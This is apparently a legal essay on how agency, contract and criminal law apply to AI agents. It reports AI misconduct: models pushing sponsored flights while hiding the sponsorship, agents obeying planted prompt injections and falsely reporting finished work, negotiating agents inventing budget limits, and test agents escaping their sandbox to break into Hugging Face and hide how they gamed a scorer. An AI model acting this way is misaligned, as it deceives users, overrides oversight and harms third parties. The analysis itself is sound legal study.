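In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the company deploying them has an interest of its own. They had 23 language models act as a travel company's booking assistant. In the system prompt, they suggested but did not require that the model favour airlines that paid the company a commission. In the main experiment, a customer asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and picked the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's brand preferences would not distort the results.

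Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% to customers who seemed poor. In another experiment, the customer asked to book a particular flight on an airline that was not a sponsor, and every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative. The researchers found no model lying about the features of either flight, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship about 65% of the time. A fiduciary's duty of disclosure would cover that omission, but a rule against false statements would not.

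A user can apparently protect herself, at least partly. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a replication on twelve models, found that adding about thirty tokens (the word fragments that models process) to the user's request removed the preference for sponsored products in every model, except when the products were harmful. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 recommended one such product, a sponsored predatory loan, in 71% of trials. The user also has to suspect a conflict before she thinks of adding the words, and the duty of loyalty exists so that she doesn't have to be suspicious.

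Cheong and colleagues treat results like these as self-dealing by the provider and a straightforward breach of loyalty. That is right only if the provider was acting for the customer. In the experiment, the model worked for a travel company that was selling to her, and a shop assistant who recommends the more expensive television owes the customer no loyalty. The models that pushed the sponsored flight were following the company's instructions. The study is better evidence of how easily an assistant can become a salesman. It takes only a few lines of text that the customer never sees, and her screen looks the same either way. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

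### Orders from strangers

*Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 collection of case studies by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, supplies much of the other evidence. As Cheong and colleagues describe the cases, AI agents gave private information to people who were not their owners, obeyed instructions that outsiders had planted in documents, and reported finishing work they had not finished. A language model processes text from a web page the same way it processes text from its user, so it may follow commands that an outsider has hidden in the page, which is called prompt injection. Developers train models to prioritize some sources of instructions over others, but the failures persist.

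The premise that outsiders can't rewrite an agent's reasoning is therefore false for AI agents, but the duty of loyalty may not depend very much on that premise. A human agent who takes a bribe is disloyal, but one who falls for a trick is at worst careless. An AI agent that follows a planted command resembles the agent who was tricked, so the useful question is whether the people who built and deployed it took reasonable care against a well-known kind of attack.

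The argument about disclosure and care is also weaker than the one about loyalty. Cheong and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written explanation of its reasoning can leave out what drove the answer. They also cite a finding that the computing an agent uses on the same coding task can vary thirtyfold between runs, so nobody can tell the user in advance what the job will cost. But few human agents could give a fully accurate account of their own thinking either, and the duty in section 8.11 of the Restatement covers facts that matter to the principal. A log of what the agent bought, from whom and at what price would supply most of those facts.

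As for the duty of care, Cheong and colleagues point out that no licensing exams, malpractice cases or professional codes define a competent AI agent. Until such standards exist, courts could compare the software with a competent human doing the same task. AI agents strain these two duties, but a company could still meet them through the software it runs.

### An agent with nothing to lose

The sanctions for disloyalty are a bigger problem, because an AI agent has no money to pay damages, no career to protect and no reason to mind dismissal. Kolt doubts, for the same reason, that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work on AI agents.

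A commission or a share of the profits doesn't motivate a program, which pursues whatever its developers built it to pursue. Developers could perhaps build an agent that cares about its own money, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to control. Harm also often comes from incompetence, which a bonus doesn't fix. A user who monitored every step would gain little from delegating. Other AI systems can do the checking, but they have similar weaknesses, and somebody still has to act on what they find. A user can easily dismiss a shopping agent, but dismissing an agent that a business depends on is expensive, and the attempt could fail if the system can resist shutdown.

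An AI agent can't fear prison, but neither can a company, and the law still deters companies because the people who own and run them care about money. Kolt himself cites an argument that AI developers may be very sensitive to their reputations and could train their agents accordingly. Sanctions can therefore influence an agent's behaviour if they fall on its developer. But a court can impose a sanction for disloyalty only on a person who owed the user loyalty.

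### Moving the duty to the provider

The person most likely to owe the user loyalty is the provider, the company that runs the agent for her. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains how this could work under existing agency law for agents that carry out transactions. The customer is the principal, the provider is her legal agent, and the software is the provider's tool. Unlike the software, a provider can owe duties and pay damages. Similarly, a client can hold a law firm to its duties no matter which associate or research program did the work.

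But the law firm agreed to represent the client. An AI provider would also have to agree to act for the user. A company that sells accounting software hasn't agreed to that, and neither has a developer that puts a model online for anyone to download. A company looks much more like a legal agent if it advertises that it will shop for people, takes the request, chooses the product and pays for it. Stanford Law School suggests that some providers may benefit from declaring an agency relationship in their terms of service. A provider that doesn't want fiduciary duties can use its terms to state that no such relationship exists.

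Such a clause would have limited effect if the facts showed an agency, because under section 1.02 the parties' label does not control. Where there is an agency, section 8.06 lets the principal consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. The agent must act in good faith, disclose the material facts and deal fairly, and the consent must concern a specific act or a specified type of transaction. A clause saying that the provider takes commissions from named airlines and ranks their flights higher might meet these requirements, but one in which the user gives up all loyalty probably wouldn't.

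The duty of care is easier to reduce, since section 8.08 makes it subject to any agreement with the principal. Lawyers have less freedom, because the American Bar Association's model rules forbid them to limit malpractice liability in advance unless the client has a separate lawyer for that agreement. AI providers have no comparable professional rule.

The provider's best defence is to design its service and terms so that it supplies a tool and never undertakes to act for anyone. To close off that kind of escape, the law professor Jack Balkin proposed in 2015 that companies holding large amounts of personal data, which he called information fiduciaries, should owe their users duties like those of professional advisers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a fiduciary with "sharply opposed loyalties" is close to a contradiction. Cheong and colleagues think the proposal fits AI agents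 better than it fitted social media, because users give agents tasks to do for them. But the United States never adopted it, as Goodman (2026) points out in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*. A court could decide by ordinary reasoning that a provider which took on a user's task became her legal agent, but it would take a legislature to impose a general duty of loyalty on everyone who supplies an AI agent.

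Consumer protection law only partly helps a user to whom nobody owes loyalty. Wu and colleagues suggest that hiding a sponsorship could violate the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices. Users can't sue under that Act, though many state statutes let consumers bring similar claims. A provider that discloses that it favours its sponsors generally deceives nobody, so the user may have no claim even if the agent always picks the worse deal for her.

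| Who runs the agent? | Who could owe the user loyalty under current law? | What else can the user rely on? |
|---|---|---|
| A company that takes on the user's task | The company, if a court finds that it agreed to act for her | Contract and consumer protection law |
| A shop or booking site that is selling to her | Usually nobody, as with a human salesperson | Consumer protection law, if the site deceives her |
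| The user, with software that somebody else wrote | Usually nobody | Negligence or product claims, if there is a company to sue |

### Senator Warner's bill

On June 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which would create duties of this kind by statute. He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. His office says in its summary, *AI AGENT Act*, that an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner".

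One part of the bill would require a platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers to let a user appoint an AI agent to shop, post and change settings for her on the same terms as if she did it herself. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission. Amazon would presumably have to admit agents that it now blocks, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that work through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does.

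The June draft then lists the agent's duties to its user. It must protect her data and not use it for advertising, avoid foreseeable harm to her, and act consistently with her directions and reasonable expectations. It must show the care of "an ordinarily prudent person". This applies a human standard to software, for which Cheong and colleagues found no standard. The agent must also keep real-time records and may not pass its authority to another company's system without her specific permission. No contract, terms of service or consent can waive these duties, so the draft is stricter than section 8.06 of the Restatement.

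However, the U.S. Senate draft places the duties on the "custodial user agent", which it defines as software. It forbids the agent to act in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", but software doesn't benefit from anything. A secret payment would go to the provider. The commission could still reach such a payment through the clauses on foreseeable harm and reasonable expectations, but the clause aimed most directly at self-dealing applies to the wrong party. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and it answers for a "pattern or practice" of violations, so a single disloyal purchase may not be enough. The draft also counts a person who runs an agent for himself as its provider. If Andrew had used OpenClaw on a large American platform, he would have had to register with the commission, and he would have been responsible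 for making his agent fulfill its duties to him.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user. It also leaves open who bears the loss if an agent misreads "book a good hotel in New York" and chooses one that is far too expensive, or if a seller's hidden text manipulates the agent. Goodman is more concerned about proof. An agent has to guess how its user weighs price against quality or ethics, and a plausible wrong guess may look just like a choice that favours the provider. Reliable records of why an agent acted don't exist yet. If an approved private body certified an agent, the agent would also be presumed to have complied, and an accuser would have to overcome that presumption. She adds that the commission has been less independent since *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire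 its members.

The bill is not law, and under current law the duty of loyalty breaks, because an AI agent can neither owe it nor be deterred by the consequences of breaching it. The provider can owe the duty in the agent's place if the user persuades a court that the provider took on her task. A shopper who uses a store's own AI assistant loses no protection, since a human salesperson owed her no loyalty either. But if she gives the same errand to software that its maker supplied only as a tool, nobody has to put her interests first. She may still have a claim if someone lied to her or built the software badly.

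## Is a contract binding when AI agents made it and no human read it?

Suppose a traveller gives her AI agent the instruction from Davis Wright Tremaine's example, "book a good hotel in New York". She has about $300 a night in mind. The agent books three non-refundable nights at $900 each. Suing the agent's provider would be slow and might fail, so she would rather not pay the hotel. Her obvious argument is that she never agreed to this room at this price. Nobody at the hotel agreed to it either, since the hotel's software took the booking.

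### What counts as agreeing

American courts judge agreement by people's words and actions, not their private thoughts. Lawyers often describe a contract as a "meeting of minds", but they don't mean it literally. If they did, two programs could never make one. *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, shows how courts decide. W. O. Lucy had wanted to buy A. H. Zehmer's farm for years. One evening in December 1952, over drinks in Zehmer's restaurant, Lucy offered $50,000 for it. Zehmer wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he and his wife agreed to sell, and both Zehmers signed. He later said he had been joking. The court still made the couple sell, because the men had discussed the deal for more than half an hour, Zehmer had rewritten the note so that his wife could sign too, and Lucy had good reason to take it seriously.

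This is the objective theory of assent. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a contract needs a "manifestation" of assent, which means words or conduct that another person can reasonably take as agreement. The same theory binds people who sign documents without reading them. Gervais and Nay conclude in *The Phantom Agent* that the sign of agreement can come from something without a mind, as long as it is attributable to someone who can be held to the commitment. The traveller has a weaker argument for escaping her contract than Zehmer, who claimed he was joking, because she wanted a room.

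Outward signs normally decide whether there is a contract, but what one side knew about the other can still undo it. If Lucy had known that Zehmer was joking, there would have been no contract.

### The electronic-commerce statutes

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew of the agents' actions or the resulting terms. According to the official comment, the intention needed to form a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

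The drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming. But in a comment on the definition, they said artificial intelligence might produce programs that learn from experience and devise their own instructions, and they invited courts to read the definition accordingly. The comment does not bind courts, but it makes it hard to argue that the Act covers only simple machines.

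The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar definition. Under a clause Baker McKenzie quote, an electronic agent's involvement alone doesn't invalidate a contract, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". They note that this leaves courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate. If a thief logs into the traveller's account and has an agent make a booking, it isn't attributable to her. If she gave the agent her card and told it to book, the booking is easy to attribute to her, despite the high price.

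In July 2024, the United Nations commission on trade law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to copy into their own statutes (UNCITRAL, 2025). It is more explicit than the American Acts. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who used the system to carry it out. An unexpected outcome alone does not prevent this. Where it is unclear who that person is, the accompanying guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

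The assumption that a person decides on each bargain is therefore false for AI agents, but the law of formation has a substitute for that decision, as it does with the vending machine. The substitute has to replace more of the decision here, because the traveller set only a vague goal in advance. Section 14 of UETA still covers her, because it does not require anyone to have chosen the terms.

UETA is much less helpful about errors. Section 10 lets a person undo a mistake made while dealing with the other side's electronic agent, such as typing 11 rooms instead of one, if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything received, and not have benefited from it. The section also covers transmission errors that an agreed security procedure would have caught. It leaves all other errors to the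 parties' contract and other law, including the law of mistake.

### Quoine v. B2C2

The ordinary law of mistake often depends on what the other side knew. The leading case on applying it to software is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. One of its officers estimated that its program, the Quoter, made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, which come from standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the Quoter to match. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and by April 19 few orders were left.

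B2C2, an English trading firm, also used software on the exchange, and its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost all of it. The software normally worked out its prices from the orders it found there. In case it found too few, Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate at the time of the trades. That night it began to offer ether at that price. The shortage of orders also distorted the exchange's calculations, so its system treated two traders who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

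In 13 trades, the system took about 3,092 bitcoin from the two traders' accounts, more than they held, in exchange for about 309 ether. That much ether would normally have cost about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a clause in Quoine's terms that made filled orders "irreversible".

Quoine's main defence was that the two traders had made a mistake about the price. Under Singapore's common law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows it. Under the more flexible rules of equity, a court can set the contract aside if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what somebody knew or should have known about the mistake, but the trades took place around midnight, when nobody at B2C2 was watching.

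Four of the five judges held that the contracts were valid, although B2C2 lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust. The majority found that a contract formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, even though no human knew of it or its terms. Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting on a trading floor that night and consider what they would have known. The judges called this "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to trade without such a meeting and had not bargained for a chance to review the results.

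The majority instead asked whether Boonen, the programmer, knew or should have known when he wrote the program that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They also considered anything he or B2C2 learned between the programming and the trades, because otherwise a company could discover a fault on an exchange, leave its program running and keep the profit.

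Boonen passed this test because the trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought such trades unlikely, had not considered how margin loans worked, and did not know about the Quoter's failure. The majority added that the traders' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

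Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority took the email as evidence only of what Boonen thought after the trades. Mance thought it showed that anyone who saw the trades would have recognised an error at once. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if told what was happening. He would have set the trades aside, since nobody suggested that undoing them would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

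The majority's answer makes sense for professional traders who had agreed to a system of final, automatic trades. But it gives companies a reason to automate, because a human trader who saw the price that night would probably have had to give the money back. B2C2 kept its claim partly because no human was there to see it.

### When nobody chose the answer

The majority could treat Boonen's state of mind as decisive because B2C2's software was deterministic. It always produced the same output from the same input, following rules Boonen had written. The trial judge warned that the law would have to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

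*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the Singapore rule, applies that phrase to algorithms whose output can vary when the input stays the same. But the main difficulty is probably that *Quoine* depends on a human having chosen the response, and with an AI agent there may be no such human. A program that flips a virtual coin is unpredictable, yet its author knows what it will do in either case. A developer could make a language model give the same answer to the same prompt every time, and still no person would have chosen that answer.

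Suppose a hotel's website lists a $900 suite for $9 by mistake. A traveller's AI agent writes in its log that the price is probably an error and that it should book before the hotel notices, then books ten suites. If the traveller had thought this herself, the hotel could probably cancel the bookings. But she was asleep, and neither she nor the engineers who trained the model knew about the mistake.

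A court following *Quoine* could examine what she knew when she started the agent, since the majority also counted the knowledge of the person who runs the algorithm. That would count against her if she had told the agent to look for pricing errors, but not if she had only asked for a bargain. Treating the note in the log as her knowledge would be a bigger step. The Restatement of Agency attributes a human agent's knowledge to the principal, but it treats a program as an instrument.

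In 2018 the UK Supreme Court remarked that judges can identify the "governing mind" of a corporation and will no doubt be able to do the same for robots. The Society for Computers and Law's *Explainable machine learning* (2020) noted that the question had not yet arisen in a UK court. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a corporation's governing mind belongs to one or more human managers.

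Mance's test avoids the difficulty because it works the same way whether or not the software follows fixed rules. American law already comes close to it. Under section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party who was wrong about a basic assumption, and did not bear the risk of that mistake, can escape the contract if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcement would be unconscionable. The unconscionability ground applies even if nobody knew of the mistake. AI agents can therefore break the assumption that a human on the other side was in a position to notice a mistake, but US law has a substitute for it. The gap is wider in Singapore, where the majority rejected Mance's approach.

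UNCITRAL considered a rule that would infer a person's state of mind from how a system was designed and put into operation, but left the question to judges. It did include an optional rule, article 8, under which one side may not rely on an automated action that the other side could not reasonably have expected, if the first side knew or should have known that the other did not expect it. The guide treats an action as unexpected if the person would have refused the contract or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms. The article covers programming errors and interference by outsiders as well as systems that work as designed.

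Article 8 would help the hotel with the $9 suites only if the traveller should have known about the mistake. The guide compares her with a reasonable person "in the same situation", but does not settle whether that person is asleep or looking at the screen. If both sides use agents, the optional rule can raise the same disagreement as in *Quoine*. Businesses can avoid that disagreement by agreeing in advance when they will reverse a trade, and such an agreement overrides article 8.

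### Bluffs that nobody planned

AI agents can also deceive each other without being told to. Gervais and Nay had two AI agents negotiate a software licence 100 times, under varying starting conditions. They told the buyer's agent to keep the cost down, preserve flexibility and get access to the source code. The seller's agent was to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither received a model contract or a list of tactics. In each negotiation, the agents exchanged messages over a limited number of rounds.

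Every session ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted exchanges. The agents wrote terms that were not in their instructions and sometimes compromised on one goal to secure a wider deal. They also opened with extreme demands and invented budget ceilings and cost constraints.

Gervais and Nay argue that these surprises strengthen the case for binding the companies that use such agents, because someone who delegates discretion takes the risk of how the agent uses it. This is persuasive for terms within the agent's task, since a company that wants an agent to find creative deals has little basis to object when the agent finds one.

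The experiment is only suggestive. It was a simulation with no money at stake, and Gervais and Nay do not report how often the agents invented terms or lied. They had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, build and run the experiment and do the first evaluation with little human steering. They also treat the perfect rate of agreement as a sign of reliability, but a negotiator who never walks away may be accepting bad deals. The agents may not have invented their tactics, since bluffing about a budget is standard advice in negotiation books, which were probably in the models' training data. Still, the experiment shows that a company can make false statements that none of its staff wrote or asked for.

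Contract law can deal with some of those statements. A person who made a contract because of a false statement of fact can cancel it if the statement was fraudulent or material, meaning likely to influence a reasonable person. Fraud generally requires someone who knew the statement was false or had no proper basis for making it, but a material misrepresentation can be innocent. If a buyer's agent falsely claims that company policy forbids paying more than $80,000, the seller may be able to cancel without showing that any person lied. But courts tolerate some posturing about price, so not every false claim about a price limit would justify cancellation.

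Damages for fraud are harder to get. Gervais and Nay rely on the rule that a principal answers for misrepresentations an agent makes with apparent authority. But that rule requires a legal agent to have committed a tort, which software cannot do. If nobody at the company knew of the lie or ignored an obvious risk of it, the seller may have to prove carelessness instead.

Duress raises a similar difficulty, because a threat has to induce the victim's agreement and software cannot be frightened. But a court can find that a threat caused an agreement without finding that anyone was afraid. If a seller threatens to publish a user's private data unless her agent signs, the log may show that the agent agreed because of the threat. If the same version of the agent still exists, experts could also rerun it without the threat, which nobody can do with a human victim.

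The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every state, defines good faith as honesty in fact and observing reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. It is hard to say whether an agent was honest when it looked for a pretext to reject a delivery, but a court can still compare its conduct with what decent businesses do.

### A good hotel in New York

The traveller's chances depend on why she ended up with the wrong booking.

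| What went wrong | US law of mistake and misrepresentation | The majority's approach in *Quoine* | UNCITRAL's optional article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent took "good" to mean $900 a night | She is bound | She is bound | She is bound, because the hotel had no reason to suspect anything |
| A software error made the agent book 11 rooms for one guest | She may escape, if the hotel had reason to notice or enforcement would be unconscionable | She is bound, unless someone at the hotel knew or had set up its software to exploit such errors | She escapes if the hotel should have noticed |
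| The hotel hid text on its page that manipulated the agent | She escapes | She probably escapes, because someone at the hotel planned it | She escapes |

In the overspending case, the traveller made no factual mistake that the law of mistake covers. The hotel displayed its price accurately, and she gave the agent no limit. Like the shop that sold Fowler his eggs, the hotel saw only an ordinary order. Credit card protections are unlikely to help her either. Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but it defines such use as use by another person who lacks authority. She gave the card details to the agent herself, and the agent is not a person. Davis Wright Tremaine also find that the existing rules on unauthorised transactions, cancellation and consumer payments offer only partial analogies.

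The software error is a closer case. If she had typed 11 herself on a site that gave her no chance to correct it, section 10 of UETA would let her undo the booking. Section 10 doesn't cover her agent's error, because it protects only an individual who made the error herself. She has to rely on the general law of mistake, and the hotel will argue that whoever chooses a faulty tool bears the risk. Her case is much stronger if she complains within the hour than if she waits until the hotel has turned other guests away.

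Hidden text should be the easiest case when the hotel planted it. If the hotel used the text to tell the agent falsely that every cheaper room in the city was taken, that was a misrepresentation. A command to ignore the budget and choose the suite fits the misrepresentation rule less well because it contains no factual claim. But the hotel still could not reasonably treat the resulting order as the traveller's agreement, just as Lucy could not have enforced a sale that he knew was a joke.

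An outsider, such as a marketer who earns a commission on each booking, might also have planted the text. In that case the Restatement protects the hotel if it acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the deception, and gave value or materially relied on the booking. The traveller would have to pay the hotel and then pursue the marketer.

Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to tailor their pages to AI agents, and thinks it may be difficult to tell legitimate persuasion from interference. One useful clue would be whether the seller hid the text from human readers. A hotel that calls itself the best in Manhattan in text anyone can see is only advertising.

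### Rules written for a human reader

Even if the traveller has to accept the booking, she might dispute the clause that forbids refunds. US courts generally enforce a website's terms if the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the user clearly showed agreement. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce terms that a website had mentioned in tiny grey type. Software that works from a page's text reads grey type as easily as black, so the premise that layout determines what a customer notices is false for such an agent. Courts could wrongly hold the traveller to every clause because her agent processed it, or to none because she didn't see them herself.

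*Register.com v. Verio* (2004) offers a partial substitute. A company's software collected data from a website every day, and the terms of use appeared only after each query. The Second Circuit held the company to those terms because it had seen them many times and knew what they were. That reasoning applies to a business that returns to the same site daily, but not to someone who books a hotel once.

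The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, drafted in 1999 for states to adopt, addresses this problem. It treats a term meant for an electronic agent as conspicuous if a reasonably configured agent could take it into account without human review. But only Virginia and Maryland adopted the Act, and it covers software and digital information, not hotel rooms. For contracts outside the Act, a court would have to reach a similar rule by analogy.

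European law relies even more on a human looking at a screen. A trader must label the final button with words such as "order with obligation to pay", or the consumer is not bound. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a hotel reservation on Booking.com and held that only the words on the button count. An AI agent can click a correctly labelled button without the consumer seeing it.

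In *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law*, Twigg-Flesner asks whether lawmakers should re-examine the assumption that consumers know less than traders. An agent can compare the cancellation terms of 40 hotels, which few people would do. But that helps the user only if the agent acts on what it finds or tells her, and the agent may be working for someone else.

Cooling-off rights work better than notice rules when an agent does the buying, because people can use them after the purchase. EU consumers usually have 14 days to withdraw from an online contract, and a person whose agent bought the wrong shoes can find out when the box arrives. The right still depends partly on notice. If the trader fails to explain it, the period can be extended by up to a year, but an explanation may go to an inbox that only the agent reads. The traveller has no such right, because the EU rules exclude hotel bookings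 for specific dates. The American federal rule gives buyers three days to cancel certain sales made at home or at temporary locations, but it doesn't cover sales made entirely online.

The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit, adopted its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* in April 2025 as a proposal for lawmakers. They cover the design and supply of digital assistants as well as the contracts that assistants make, and they limit when an assistant's acts count as the consumer's own. They would also give the consumer a chance to confirm or object before the assistant commits to a contract, so the traveller would have seen the $900 price in time. But if her agent asks for confirmation often enough, she may start approving without reading, as most people already do with terms of service.

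## Who is guilty when an AI agent does what would be a crime for a person?

A court can enforce a contract that no human read because contract law depends mostly on outward signs of agreement. Nearly all serious crimes, however, also require a guilty state of mind, or mens rea. A woman who takes a stranger's suitcase from an airport carousel is a thief if she knows it isn't hers, but she has committed no crime if she mistook it for her own. When an AI agent breaks into a computer, there may be no human who had that guilty state of mind.

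### Four levels of guilt

American lawyers usually learn mens rea from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. Many states adopted large parts of it. Congress did not, but federal judges often use the Code's vocabulary. Section 2.02 sets out four levels of mens rea: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

Suppose a builder knocks down a shed and kills a man who was sleeping inside. The builder acted purposely if he wanted to kill the man. He acted knowingly if he only wanted to clear the land but was practically certain that the man would die. If he saw a sleeping bag through the window, realised that someone might be inside and carried on, he was reckless, because he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If it never occurred to him to look, though any reasonable builder would have, he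 was negligent. Recklessness and negligence both require a "gross deviation" from acceptable behaviour, so a person can lose a lawsuit for carelessness that isn't a crime.

One crime can require different mental states for its different parts. A man who intentionally punches a stranger can be guilty of assaulting a federal officer even if he didn't know the stranger was one. Much of the argument about AI agents and hacking depends on this feature of criminal law.

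Jurors can't observe a defendant's thoughts, so they infer them from conduct. Someone who tries hundreds of stolen passwords until one opens a company's server evidently wanted to get in. The inference holds only if a purposeful act reflects some person's purpose, but an AI agent can try the same passwords just as methodically when no person wanted it to.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a test in which models try to exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without some of the safeguards in its public products, to measure the most the models could do.

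The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Published figures for the size of the attack vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before anyone knew whose software was responsible. It described one agent system and more than 17,000 recorded events, each an individual action. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, later found that 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that 700 of them then joined the attack (Forlini (2026), in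 *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents ran on two models, mainly an internal research prototype.

The length of the attack depends on the starting point used. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11 and the intrusion there ended around July 13, which fits the "roughly two-and-a-half days" in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives six days, which probably includes the time the agents spent looking for a way in.

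METR and Redwood Research found that the agents already had a way to produce the test answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could hide how they had got them. OpenAI had first thought they were after the answers. One agent noted in its reasoning as it worked that the target was an outside company and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." Other agents declined to join in. If human employees had left this record, prosecutors would have a motive, a cover-up and something close to a written confession. But a court can't convict the agents, because they aren't people, so a prosecutor would have to look at the humans involved.

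### What the staff knew

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27, according to Axios, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident on July 5, blocked one known route, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board, and within days the agents had set up a new one.

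OpenAI says it traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, after an internal alert the day before. According to the California complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. On either account, nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was going on.

OpenAI's account also contains evidence that better precautions were available. OpenAI already had software that monitors the reasoning that models write out as they work, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Some models had also been rewarded during training for getting around the limits of their test environments. The California complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during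 testing. These facts are good evidence of carelessness, perhaps of recklessness, but they don't show that anyone wanted to enter Hugging Face's computers.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, a Claude model had got into the real systems of outside organisations. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Staff had told the models to break into a fictional target and had said that they had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that ran the test environment, and neither company knew this.

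The three Claude models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 considered the possibility but dismissed it, and an unreleased test model eventually stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases. For criminal law, the important difference from the OpenAI case is that Anthropic's staff did ask for a break-in, but they were wrong about whose computers were being targeted, as the woman at the carousel was wrong about the suitcase. According to Axios, Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing.

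### The federal hacking statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Amazon used against Perplexity, contains several offences. The most basic, in section 1030(a)(2), applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a "protected" computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Practically any computer connected to the internet is protected, including Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had not authorised the access, and the agents obtained information, including private code.

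The next element is a person who did the accessing, and the Act's definition of a person includes a corporation. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit decided that this person was the user, not the company behind the AI assistant. OpenAI is easier to identify as the one who accessed Hugging Face, because it built the agents, ran them on its own systems and gave them their tasks, so there was no other user to blame.

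The case fails because the crime must be committed "intentionally". On the public evidence, OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to attack targets inside a closed test and had tried to keep the agents there. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about an agent whose developer and operator did not anticipate its conduct. The law firm adds that earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could change the analysis.

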